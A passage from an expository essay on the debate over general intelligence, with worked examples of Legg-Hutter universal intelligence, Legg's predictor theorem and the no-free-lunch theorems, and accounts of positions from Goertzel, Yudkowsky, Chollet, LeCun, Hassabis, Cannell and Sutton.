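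He then looked for ways to make the search practical, including genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are programs. Goertzel thought it worked fine when the goal was simple and the environment not too complex. But moderately complex problems took days on 2002 hardware, and for steering a real system towards complex goals he wrote that "millennia might be an optimistic estimate". He expected recurrent networks trained by backpropagation to be "even more ridiculously inefficient". The essay gives no timings for specific problems. His judgment of backpropagation has held up less well than his judgment of genetic programming, because networks trained by backpropagation later became the dominant approach to speech recognition and translation.

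In the essay, then, Goertzel accepted nearly all of Yudkowsky's factual claims. He still thought an AI more intelligent than its creators would need the split between current program and metaprogram, but only after much other engineering had given the metaprogram something better than exhaustive search. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) calls the main ingredient "cognitive synergy", in which different learning processes share intermediate results and help one another out of dead ends. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that a useful knowledge base would have to combine many processes. They disagreed about whether one of those processes alone should be called "general".

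### Intelligence with and without its cost

Legg and Hutter worked out what a measure of intelligence looks like if it ignores cost entirely. In their framework an agent π chooses actions, and an environment μ returns observations and rewards that add up to at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description.

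The formula favours breadth. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a simple agent that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This agent would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, so it scores higher than Deep Blue. By this standard, Goertzel is right that a weak method with a wide range can have more general intelligence than a powerful specialist.

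AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every environment compatible with its history and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but the formula gives it the maximum score because the formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can compute for as long as it needs before acting.

Universal intelligence does penalise wasteful trial and error in the environment. An agent can't recover rewards it misses while learning, so an evolutionary algorithm that tests its candidates in the environment loses reward with every bad one. If it tests the same candidates in an internal simulation, it loses no reward, however much computation the simulation uses.

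Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a test is not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true value in the limit. The measure's weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the formula's appeal to Occam's razor. This matters in practice because in a world where chess mattered more than everything else combined, Deep Blue would beat the agent with the table.

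In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) changed both features. His "pragmatic general intelligence" replaces the fixed weights with probability distributions over goals and environments, to reflect the specialisation of humans and practical AI systems. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" normalises this capability by the computational resources used, which expresses his 2002 comparison between brains and evolution mathematically.

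Including computation in a measure can reverse how it ranks two agents. Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits. Agent A searches exhaustively through possible strategies, and agent B applies a few quick rules of thumb. The simplest way to include computation is to divide each agent's weighted reward by the number of operations it uses.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
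|---|---|---|
| Reward in the 1-bit environment (weight 1/2) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reward in the 2-bit environment (weight 1/4) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reward in the 3-bit environment (weight 1/8) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Operations used | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| Weighted total per million operations | 0.00000079 | 0.60 |

A is the more intelligent agent if we ignore resource use, but dividing intelligence by the resources used puts B ahead by a factor of about 760,000. Goertzel can say that evolution resembles A, and Yudkowsky can reply that nobody has enough resources to run A.

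Dividing the score by the number of operations, however, gives too much credit for using little computation. An agent C that acts at random, earns 0.1 in each environment and uses ten operations would score 8,750 per million operations. That is more than 14,000 times B's result, although C has learned nothing. It would be more sensible to give every agent the same number of operations and compare their rewards. Yudkowsky's test is closer to this than to a ratio, because he wanted hard problems to come within reach and gave no credit to useless agents for using little computation.

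*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, describes general intelligence as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", which makes efficiency part of the definition. By contrast, Goertzel's 2021 review keeps the ability to achieve complex goals as one aspect of intelligence, but he maintains that no single number can measure the whole.

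### Does simplicity include tractability?

The two men also argued about whose concept was more basic. Goertzel's side again comes from Yudkowsky's quotations, this time from 15 April. Goertzel said that his definition of pattern allowed several kinds of simplicity, including "brevity of runtime", and that Yudkowsky's tractability was the special case in which simplicity is some average of the space and time used. Yudkowsky answered that he had not seen this in what he was reading, and that the relation was the reverse, with short programs being a special case of short running times.

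Goertzel was right that the 1992 formula has a term for running time. But Yudkowsky's reading was natural, because Goertzel's March essay does not mention running time as a kind of simplicity and refers readers to algorithmic information theory, where simplicity normally means program length.

Neither program length nor running time is a special case of the other. A program that prints a trillion zeros is short but takes a long time to run. The table of sums from Yudkowsky's side of the argument is enormous, but looking up an entry is quick. Goertzel's formula is still the more general framework, because its weights can express length alone, time alone or a mixture. Yudkowsky thought the choice of words mattered even if the mathematics could be translated, because a researcher who looks for "simplicity" will build a different AI from one who looks for "useful complexity".

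Eighteen years later Goertzel returned to the question. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, admits to earlier "laxity" about what simplicity meant. The paper sets out formal criteria for a simplicity measure, and both program length and running time meet them. It then recommends using several measures side by side and keeping the candidates that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on one. For example, take three programs that do the same job:

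- P has 100 bits and needs 1,000 steps.
- Q has 200 bits and needs 10 steps.
- R has 250 bits and needs 500 steps.

Q beats R on both measures, so R drops out. P and Q both stay, because P is shorter and Q is faster. This account treats length and running time as separate measures, so neither side wins the argument over which one includes the other. But the theory can no longer be used to settle the case that started the dispute, because a black-box method with little code and a long search can be Pareto-optimal, and so can a system with a lot of built-in knowledge and a short search.

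Running time also leaves out the computation needed to find a program, which worried Yudkowsky most. His distance measures that computation, whereas C(y, z) is the number of steps needed to run a program that someone already has. The combination of the lock with ten silent dials is 30 digits long and takes seconds to enter, so it is simple by either of Goertzel's measures, but finding it takes about 10³⁰ tries. Goertzel could perhaps add search time as a further measure, but its value would depend on which system is searching and what that system already knows, as Yudkowsky had said.

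On 13 April Goertzel had written that he and his collaborator Pei Wang could resolve 75% of their differences once they had a common language, and attributed the rest to intuition. A common language would resolve much of the quarrel over simplicity, but the distinction between running a solution and finding one would remain.

### Legg's theorem on simple predictors

Goertzel assumes that the only obstacle is a lack of computing power, and that with enough of it, a short program would be as intelligent as anyone could wish. In a later paper, he repeats that near-infinite computing resources would allow a very brief program to produce a nearly optimal agent. A theorem Legg proved in 2006 is a serious objection, because the limit it establishes holds even with unlimited time, memory and data.

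In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that any predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. A simple program therefore cannot learn all the sequences up to a high complexity.

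For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every bit. A program runs p on the bits so far and outputs the opposite of its guess. If p always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111…, and if p guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 1010…. The sequence is hardly more complex than p, because its program consists of p and a short instruction to flip the guess. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so p's complexity must be at least about n.

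Random guessing does not help, since a program can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to choose and output that bit, keeping the predictor's accuracy at roughly chance. Legg also notes that the argument holds for measures of complexity that include running time, so Goertzel cannot avoid it by defining simplicity that way. The argument also applies to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards.

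A few hundred lines of code are roughly 100,000 bits, so a program only slightly longer can generate a sequence that the code completely fails to predict. This limit also applies to Goertzel's metaprogram. It may wait forever for candidate programs that never finish unless it has a rule for stopping them, and that rule makes it an ordinary computable predictor to which the theorem applies.

Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits can learn every sequence up to complexity n if it contains one particular number, the count of programs of n bits or less that generate infinite sequences. The predictor uses this number to determine when to stop waiting for the other programs. It must have this knowledge from the start, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's emphasis on the knowledge base. Similarly, a neural network's weights make it more complex in Legg's sense if they come from earlier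 training on other data, so a large trained model has a much higher ceiling than the few pages of code that trained it. Weights learned from the sequence itself add no complexity, because the training code and the sequence determine them.

The theorem also implies that, above some level of complexity, it is impossible to prove mathematically that any particular program learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. Legg puts this level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

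But the sequences that cause the trouble take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. If a sequence breaks this condition at its hundredth bit, computing its first hundred bits takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. So Goertzel's claim still holds for practical purposes, because a short program can learn practically any sequence a physical process could be expected to compute.

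The program is also as wasteful as he said. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one that fits, which takes about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps. At a billion steps a second, the prediction after 20 bits takes 73 minutes and the prediction after 30 bits takes 146 years. It can't try a rule that needs 100 bits to write down until it has seen 100 bits, when a single prediction takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

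Legg's result also covers only learning in the limit, with no bound on how many mistakes the predictor makes first. He thought a more useful theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictor's resources, and might also cover how quickly the predictor learns. He expected that analysis to be much harder.

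## The argument that no learner is general

Legg's theorem shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequences. Wolpert and Macready (1997) had earlier proved, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, that no search algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Prominent AI researchers have since cited this result as proof that general intelligence does not exist. If they are right, Yudkowsky's verdict on neural networks and evolution is true but uninformative, because it would apply equally to human beings.

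### What the theorem states

A search problem here is a function f that gives a score to each of a finite number of candidates. With |X| candidates and |Y| possible scores, there are |Y|^|X| such functions. A search algorithm chooses each new candidate on the basis of the ones it has already tried and their scores. After m tries it has a list of m scores, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

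Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible function f. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a produces the list d in m tries on f. If the algorithm involves no chance, this is either 0 or 1, so each sum simply counts the functions that produce the list. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores, such as the best score so far or the number of tries before the optimum, therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

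The theorem weights every function equally. It counts only the new candidates an algorithm tries, ignoring repeats and running time. It applies only to algorithms that rely solely on the candidates' scores, which includes evolutionary algorithms but excludes methods that reason about partial solutions.

The no-free-lunch theorem also requires the numbers of candidates and scores to be finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. This makes little difference in practice, because a computer stores each number in 32 or 64 bits and so searches only a finite set.

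### A proof with eight functions

A small example has three candidates, A, B and C, each with a score of 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. The goal is to find a candidate that scores 1. Search 1 tries A, then B, then C. Search 2 starts with C, then tries A before B if C scored 1, and B before A if C scored 0. Both searches test all three candidates, even after finding a 1, so that we can compare their full lists of scores.

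| Scores of A, B, C | List from search 1 | Tries to first 1 | List from search 2 | Tries to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | – | 000 | – |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 010 | 2 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Each search produces each of the eight possible lists exactly once. On the seven functions that contain a 1, each search needs 11 tries in total. Search 2 needs two fewer tries than search 1 on 001 and one fewer on 011, but two more on 100 and one more on 110.

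To see why this has to happen, suppose search 2 has tried C and found a 0. That leaves four possible functions, 000, 010, 100 and 110. Two have a 1 at A and two have a 1 at B, so it makes no difference which candidate the search tries next. The same holds at every stage of any search, with any number of candidates, because among the remaining functions every possible score occurs equally often at each untried candidate.

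Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, describes this as a game against an adversary who makes up the function during the search. Whenever the algorithm tries a new candidate, the adversary picks a score at random and records it. Every function is equally likely to result, but the scores don't depend on the algorithm's choices, so no choice can be expected to score better than another. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all functions, hill climbing does no better than hill descending, even when the goal is to reach the top.

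Neural networks usually learn from a fixed set of examples, and Wolpert had proved similar theorems for that setting a year earlier. Suppose a learner knows the scores of A and B and must predict the score of C. Two functions match any pair of known scores, one with a 0 at C and the other with a 1, so every deterministic rule is right on exactly four of the eight functions. This count leaves out inputs in the training set, since any learner can get those right by memorising them.

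Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation is the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. Each algorithm is trained on part of the data, and the one that best predicts the rest is kept. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst one. Averaged over all functions, the two methods do equally well. Nobody would use anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert maintains that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that justifies preferring cross-validation.

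### Which sets of problems give no free lunch

The averages can also be equal over far fewer functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly when this happens for a finite set of equally likely functions. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, states their result that all algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set.

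The set {001, 010, 100} is closed under permutation, and both searches need six tries in total to find the 1 in all three functions. Yudkowsky's silent lock is a larger version of this problem. One combination scores 1 and all the others score 0. Each combination is equally likely to be the right one, so no order of trying them is better than any other.

In the set {001, 011, 111}, the scores never fall from left to right. Shuffling 001 can give 010, which is not in the set. Search 1 needs six tries in total and search 2 needs three, so search 2 is better on this set.

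Very few sets are closed under permutation. With three candidates and two scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are. With ten candidates and two scores, the share is about one in 10³⁰⁵. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (2001) proves that the share is negligible in general. This does not show that the theorem fails to apply to real problems, because nobody draws the problems they want to solve at random from all possible sets. The paper's more relevant argument is that classes of practical problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation. For example, a slightly longer aircraft wing usually performs slightly better or slightly worse. Shuffling the scores of all possible wings would give neighbouring designs unrelated scores, and engineers don't face problems like that.

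However, making some functions more likely than others is not enough to give one search an advantage. Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to unequal probabilities, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) describes the crucial condition as a "(block) uniform" distribution, meaning that functions that are shuffles of one another must be equally likely. Suppose 001, 010 and 100 each have a probability of 30%, 111 has 10%, and the other four functions never occur. This distribution is far from uniform, yet both searches need 1.9 tries on average.

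Wolpert and Macready express the connection between algorithm and world in one formula:

P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) P(f)

The first factor depends on the algorithm, and P(f) is the probability of encountering the function f. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the world, meaning it produces good scores on the functions that are likely to come up. If the sorted functions run the other way, as in {100, 110, 111}, search 1 needs three tries and search 2 needs six. Someone who knows that the scores are sorted, but not in which direction, has no reason to prefer either search. Wolpert and Macready insist that structure justifies an algorithm only if the structure is known and influences the choice of algorithm.

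### Culberson on evolutionary algorithms

When Culberson wrote, people often promoted genetic algorithms as methods that need no prior knowledge. He compared them to a blind man in the film *UHF* who gives a Rubik's cube a random twist and asks his friend whether it is solved. When the friend says no, the man twists it again.

Culberson calculated how few problems a blind search algorithm can solve. Suppose the candidates are strings of n bits and no two have the same score. An algorithm that makes t tries will find the best string on at most a fraction t/2ⁿ of the possible functions. For strings of 100 bits and a limit of n³ tries, or one million, that fraction is about one in 10²⁴.

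Culberson applied the theorem to two ideas that researchers used to justify genetic algorithms. One was John Holland's schema theorem, which roughly states that if a group of strings shares certain bits and has above-average fitness, its share of the population grows from one generation to the next. Culberson did not dispute the mathematics, but a similar theorem holds for every other way of grouping the strings, and none of these theorems shows that selecting fitter strings is a good way to search an arbitrary function.

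The other idea was to improve the search by changing how strings represent numbers. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so mutation has to flip four bits to get from one to the other. In Gray code they are 0100 and 1100, which differ by a single bit. If we apply the Gray code repeatedly to one problem, we get back to the original after fewer than 2n rounds for strings of n bits. Averaged over all the problems in this cycle, the recoding makes no difference to any algorithm's performance, so an encoding helps only if it suits the problem. This is stronger evidence than the average over all functions, because the set is tiny and its members are easy to compute if the original is.

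The figure of one in 10²⁴ is less worrying than it looks, because almost all of those functions are so irregular that the shortest way to describe one is to list the scores of all 10³⁰ strings. Culberson himself thought that the no-free-lunch theorems restrict evolutionary algorithms much less than the standard conjectures of complexity theory do. Those conjectures concern problems with short descriptions and apply even to an algorithm that reads the full description, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems apply only to blind search.

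He did not accept nature as a counterexample either, because in his view the fact that life evolved does not imply that genetic search is an efficient universal problem solver.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* to argue against the idea that an AI could improve itself until it far surpassed humans. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" from the theorem. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, he argued, we can understand it only with respect to a specific problem. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

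Chollet also gave evidence that does not depend on the theorem. He wrote that every intelligent system we know is specialised, with a Go program specialised for Go, an octopus for being an octopus, and a human for being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and moving eyes. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet called intelligence "situational", with the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture.

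Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it matters. He argued that a learner needs to do well only in environments like our universe, which he called "low-entropy", meaning that it has regularities and the future resembles the past. His example was Laplace's rule of succession, a method of predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next flip. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6.

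We can work out what the rule gains and loses by comparing it with a predictor that always predicts 50%. This predictor gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips a probability of 1 in 1,024.

| Heads in ten flips | Number of sequences | Probability of each under Laplace's rule | Compared with 1 in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 2 | 1 in 11 | 93 times as high |
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 1 in 110 | 9.3 times as high |
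| 2 or 8 | 90 | 1 in 495 | 2.1 times as high |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 1 in 1,320 | 0.78 times as high |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 1 in 2,310 | 0.44 times as high |
| 5 | 252 | 1 in 2,772 | 0.37 times as high |

There is no free lunch here, because each predictor's probabilities add up to 1, so doing better on some sequences means doing worse on others. Laplace's rule does worse on 912 of the 1,024 sequences, but never by more than a factor of 2.7, and it can do better by a factor of 93. Over 100 flips, the largest loss is a factor of 8 and the largest gain is a factor of about 10²⁸. Yudkowsky concluded that the losses, though unavoidable, are fairly small.

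He then ranked predictors by generality. A rule that always gives heads a 73% probability works well for only one kind of coin, while Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule learns only that heads comes up a third of the time. Solomonoff induction would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. This ranking depends on the world containing patterns, but so does Chollet's evidence about octopuses and humans.

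The sorted functions show how little a learner may need to know in advance. Suppose the scores are sorted but could run in either direction, so that the five functions 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100 are equally likely. Searches 1 and 2 each need eight tries in total. A search that tries C first and then jumps to A needs only seven, because it uses the first score to infer the direction. Chollet is right that this search suits a particular class of problems, but Yudkowsky argues that such a class can be very broad.

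He made a similar reply about the octopus. The part of the human brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always gives 73%, in which case it could never learn to move eight arms. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but can move to any other value with enough experience. He didn't know which, and thought it hardly mattered, since people learn to drive cars and fly aircraft using the rest of their intelligence. They can also walk on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived.

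The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, considered it trivial that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. He thought that citing this to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

Wolpert's later account supports part of this reply. He writes that the theorems should not be read as advocating a uniform distribution over problems, which he uses only as a mathematical tool. That removes the premise Chollet needed to move from claims about "all possible problems" to claims about the intelligence of actual beings. But Wolpert also denies that an appeal to simplicity can refute the theorems. In his view, Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs assumes a particular distribution. Two universes may have produced the same observations so far and differ from now on, so no past data can reveal which one we are in.

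Yudkowsky therefore has to assume that the world will continue to have regularities that simple programs can capture, which mathematics cannot prove. The assumption is modest, and scientists rely on something like it whenever they test a theory on new data. But it does little to support the methods he had criticised in 2002. Learners that find these regularities will do better, and he gave no argument that neural networks or evolutionary algorithms would find them efficiently.

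His use of the word "general" had also shifted. In the 2017 reply, published by MIRI, he described Solomonoff induction as "extremely general but utterly intractable", a combination that his 2002 definition rules out. Here he used the word much as Goertzel had.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the human brain

The argument returned in December 2025, when the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun told the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans play terribly because they lack the memory and speed to explore a large tree of moves.

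Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system in practice has to specialise to some degree in the distribution of problems it is learning. But he thought the brain's architecture was general in the sense of a Turing machine, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He regarded both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines.

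Hassabis's concession is correct and doesn't weaken his case, but his positive argument is weaker. A machine that can run any program does not necessarily learn the right one, as Siegelmann and Sontag's untrained network shows. His claim, taken literally, also conflicts with Legg's theorem. The sequences that defeat a given learner may never matter in practice, but if the argument is about practice, a Turing machine with unlimited memory is irrelevant. Goertzel had defended evolution in much the same way, and Yudkowsky's objection to that defence applies to Hassabis too.

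Hassabis was more persuasive about chess. He was amazed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747. LeCun's example shows that people are worse than machines at one task, but a generalist may be worse at every task than a specialist in that task. People also overcame their weakness at chess by building machines that play it, and a measure of human generality should arguably count that.

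### "Superhuman adaptable intelligence"

Two months later LeCun and three co-authors developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. They maintain that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. Some animals can echolocate better than people can. Humans are impressively adaptable, but only within the range of tasks for which they evolved.

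In reply to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had taken his side, the paper grants for the sake of argument that brains are approximately Turing-complete. It argues that with finite memory, time and attention, they can still represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of all functions. A rough calculation shows that this is true. A function that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs needs 2⁶⁰ bits to write down, unless it has a regularity that allows a shorter description. To store one function without such regularity, each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses would have to hold more than 11,000 bits.

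But this argument applies to every physical system, including any AI that LeCun and his co-authors hope to see, because none could learn most functions of that kind. Nobody would want to learn a function with no regularity anyway. We therefore can't use the size of the inaccessible part to distinguish a human from an octopus, or a good learner from a bad one.

The paper argues that a useful definition of artificial general intelligence must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and finds that the well-known definitions do not meet these criteria. It uses the no-free-lunch theorem to reject definitions that cover every computable task. It also restates the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero.

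The energy argument differs from Wolpert and Macready's, whose theorem has no energy budget and would hold with unlimited computing power. It assumes that each task needs its own share of the energy, which is false whenever tasks have something in common. An adding circuit, for example, uses the same parts for every possible sum. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure, but stress that tasks can also compete and worsen performance on each other.

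The paper's objection to Legg and Hutter's definition has a similar flaw. It classes the definition as not feasible because no finite system could have strong ability in every computable environment. But universal intelligence is a scale, and a system can score well on it without excelling everywhere. The scale also gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones, so the equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply. A better reason to doubt the measure's usefulness is that, as Legg admits, nobody can calculate it exactly.

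The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), rather than general intelligence, as the goal of AI research. Such a system could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The paper measures SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. It favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions.

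This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by general intelligence, despite the different name. Goldfeder and colleagues describe humans as able to accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is roughly his definition of a general learner. They reply that the name given to a whole field's goal matters, and that calling humans general encourages researchers merely to imitate them. That is a reasonable concern about research priorities, but it doesn't show that broadly capable learners are impossible.

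The new definition also shares a problem with the old ones. The paper rejects OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but measuring speed of adaptation requires a set of tasks too. The paper limits them to tasks with utility and leaves "utility" undefined, much as Yudkowsky left his "wide range" undefined in 2002. It also does not specify whether speed is measured in hours, examples or computation, which matters because a learner that needs few examples may need an enormous amount of computation.

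The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. It cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a case where concentrating on one domain worked well. AlphaFold's success shows that a specialist can be excellent, but the paper does not compare it with a broader system that had the same resources. The slogan is also about trained models. One training method could produce both models, and it would then be a good candidate for a general learner even if each model could do only one job. The paper allows for this possibility when it accepts that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge of a domain.

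### From all problems to real ones

Wolpert and Macready proved that no algorithm does better than another on average over all possible problems. Real problems are a tiny and very unusual subset of these, so the proof does not rule out a learner that does well on a wide range of them. There could still be such a limit for some other reason. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems as uninteresting, on the grounds that an intelligence needs to do well only in most environments, but then raises the possibility that generalising is very hard. Goldfeder and colleagues offer one possible reason, that many planning problems become intractable in the worst case. However, the worst case may be rare, and people make plans every day without solving it.

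Structure in the world also doesn't guarantee that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms will do well. Searches 1 and 2 face equally orderly functions when the scores are sorted, but whichever one goes the wrong way takes twice as many tries. Claiming that a method is a general learner therefore requires evidence about both the method and the problems people have. Wolpert and Macready warned that success on a few sample problems is of limited use because it may not carry over to others. Better evidence would come from testing the method on many problems that its designers did not choose, or from measuring directly whether its inductive bias favours the kinds of solution that real problems tend to have.

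## The case that trained networks became general

Wolpert and Macready's theorem allows for a learner that does well on real problems, and since 2015 several writers have argued that neural networks have become one. In their view, even a training method as simple and generic as Yudkowsky said can produce a general model, given enough data and computation.

The idea that trained networks could become general is much older than the evidence for it. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in 1983. Wright (2026) thinks the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and he doubts that even Hinton had the whole picture.

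### A small program that learns a large one

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two theories of the human brain. According to the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, evolution gave the mind many specialised programs, for tasks such as recognising faces or watching for predators. Cannell instead thinks that a newborn brain has little more than a learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that it learns everything else. Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter adopts Cosmides and Tooby's framework and describes general intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised processes.

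Cannell's universal learning machine has three parts: an initial preference for some models of the world over others, a goal, and an algorithm that revises the model as observations come in. He expects the initial preference to take far fewer bits than the model the machine eventually learns. Before it has learned anything, the machine is therefore a short program with a large memory full of noise.

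Cannell's main evidence comes from brains that receive unusual inputs. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed detectors like those of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Blind people who find their way by listening to echoes process them largely in "visual" cortex. Cannell infers that the cortex uses one learning algorithm throughout, and that the incoming data determine what each part does.

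He adds that the genome cannot list every connection in a large brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even a genome devoted entirely to wiring would have only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. But a short program can generate a complex circuit, so a small genome could still encode some innate skills. Cannell also concedes that the same modules appear in the same places in every human brain, which seems to favour Cosmides and Tooby.

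Cannell's theory is hard to refute. He argues that finding things brains can't learn in practice would not disprove it, just as an old Intel 486 chip is still a Turing machine even if it can't finish some calculation within our lifetimes. This is a fair defence of universality, but Yudkowsky's tractability test is about these practical failures.

Cannell also thought deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, had proved that simple architectures and universal learning were a path to general AI. He cited its success in vision, speech recognition and Atari games. This was premature in 2015, because researchers had trained separate networks for these tasks, which showed only that one method could produce many specialized networks.

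### Sutton on cheaper computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argues from history for the same kind of method. He claims that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin". Researchers usually work as if the available computation were fixed, which makes expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually overtake the rest. Sutton names two, search and learning. He concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", which discover knowledge for themselves.

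In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later did better still, using even less human knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with networks that have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. In 1994, Moravec had cited both fields as evidence against neural networks.

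Sutton's chess example is weaker. He attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive search, whereas Simon and Munakata attributed most of its improvement between the two matches to chess knowledge. His list also contains only famous successes and omits problems on which search and learning made no progress, so we can't infer from it how often the lesson holds.

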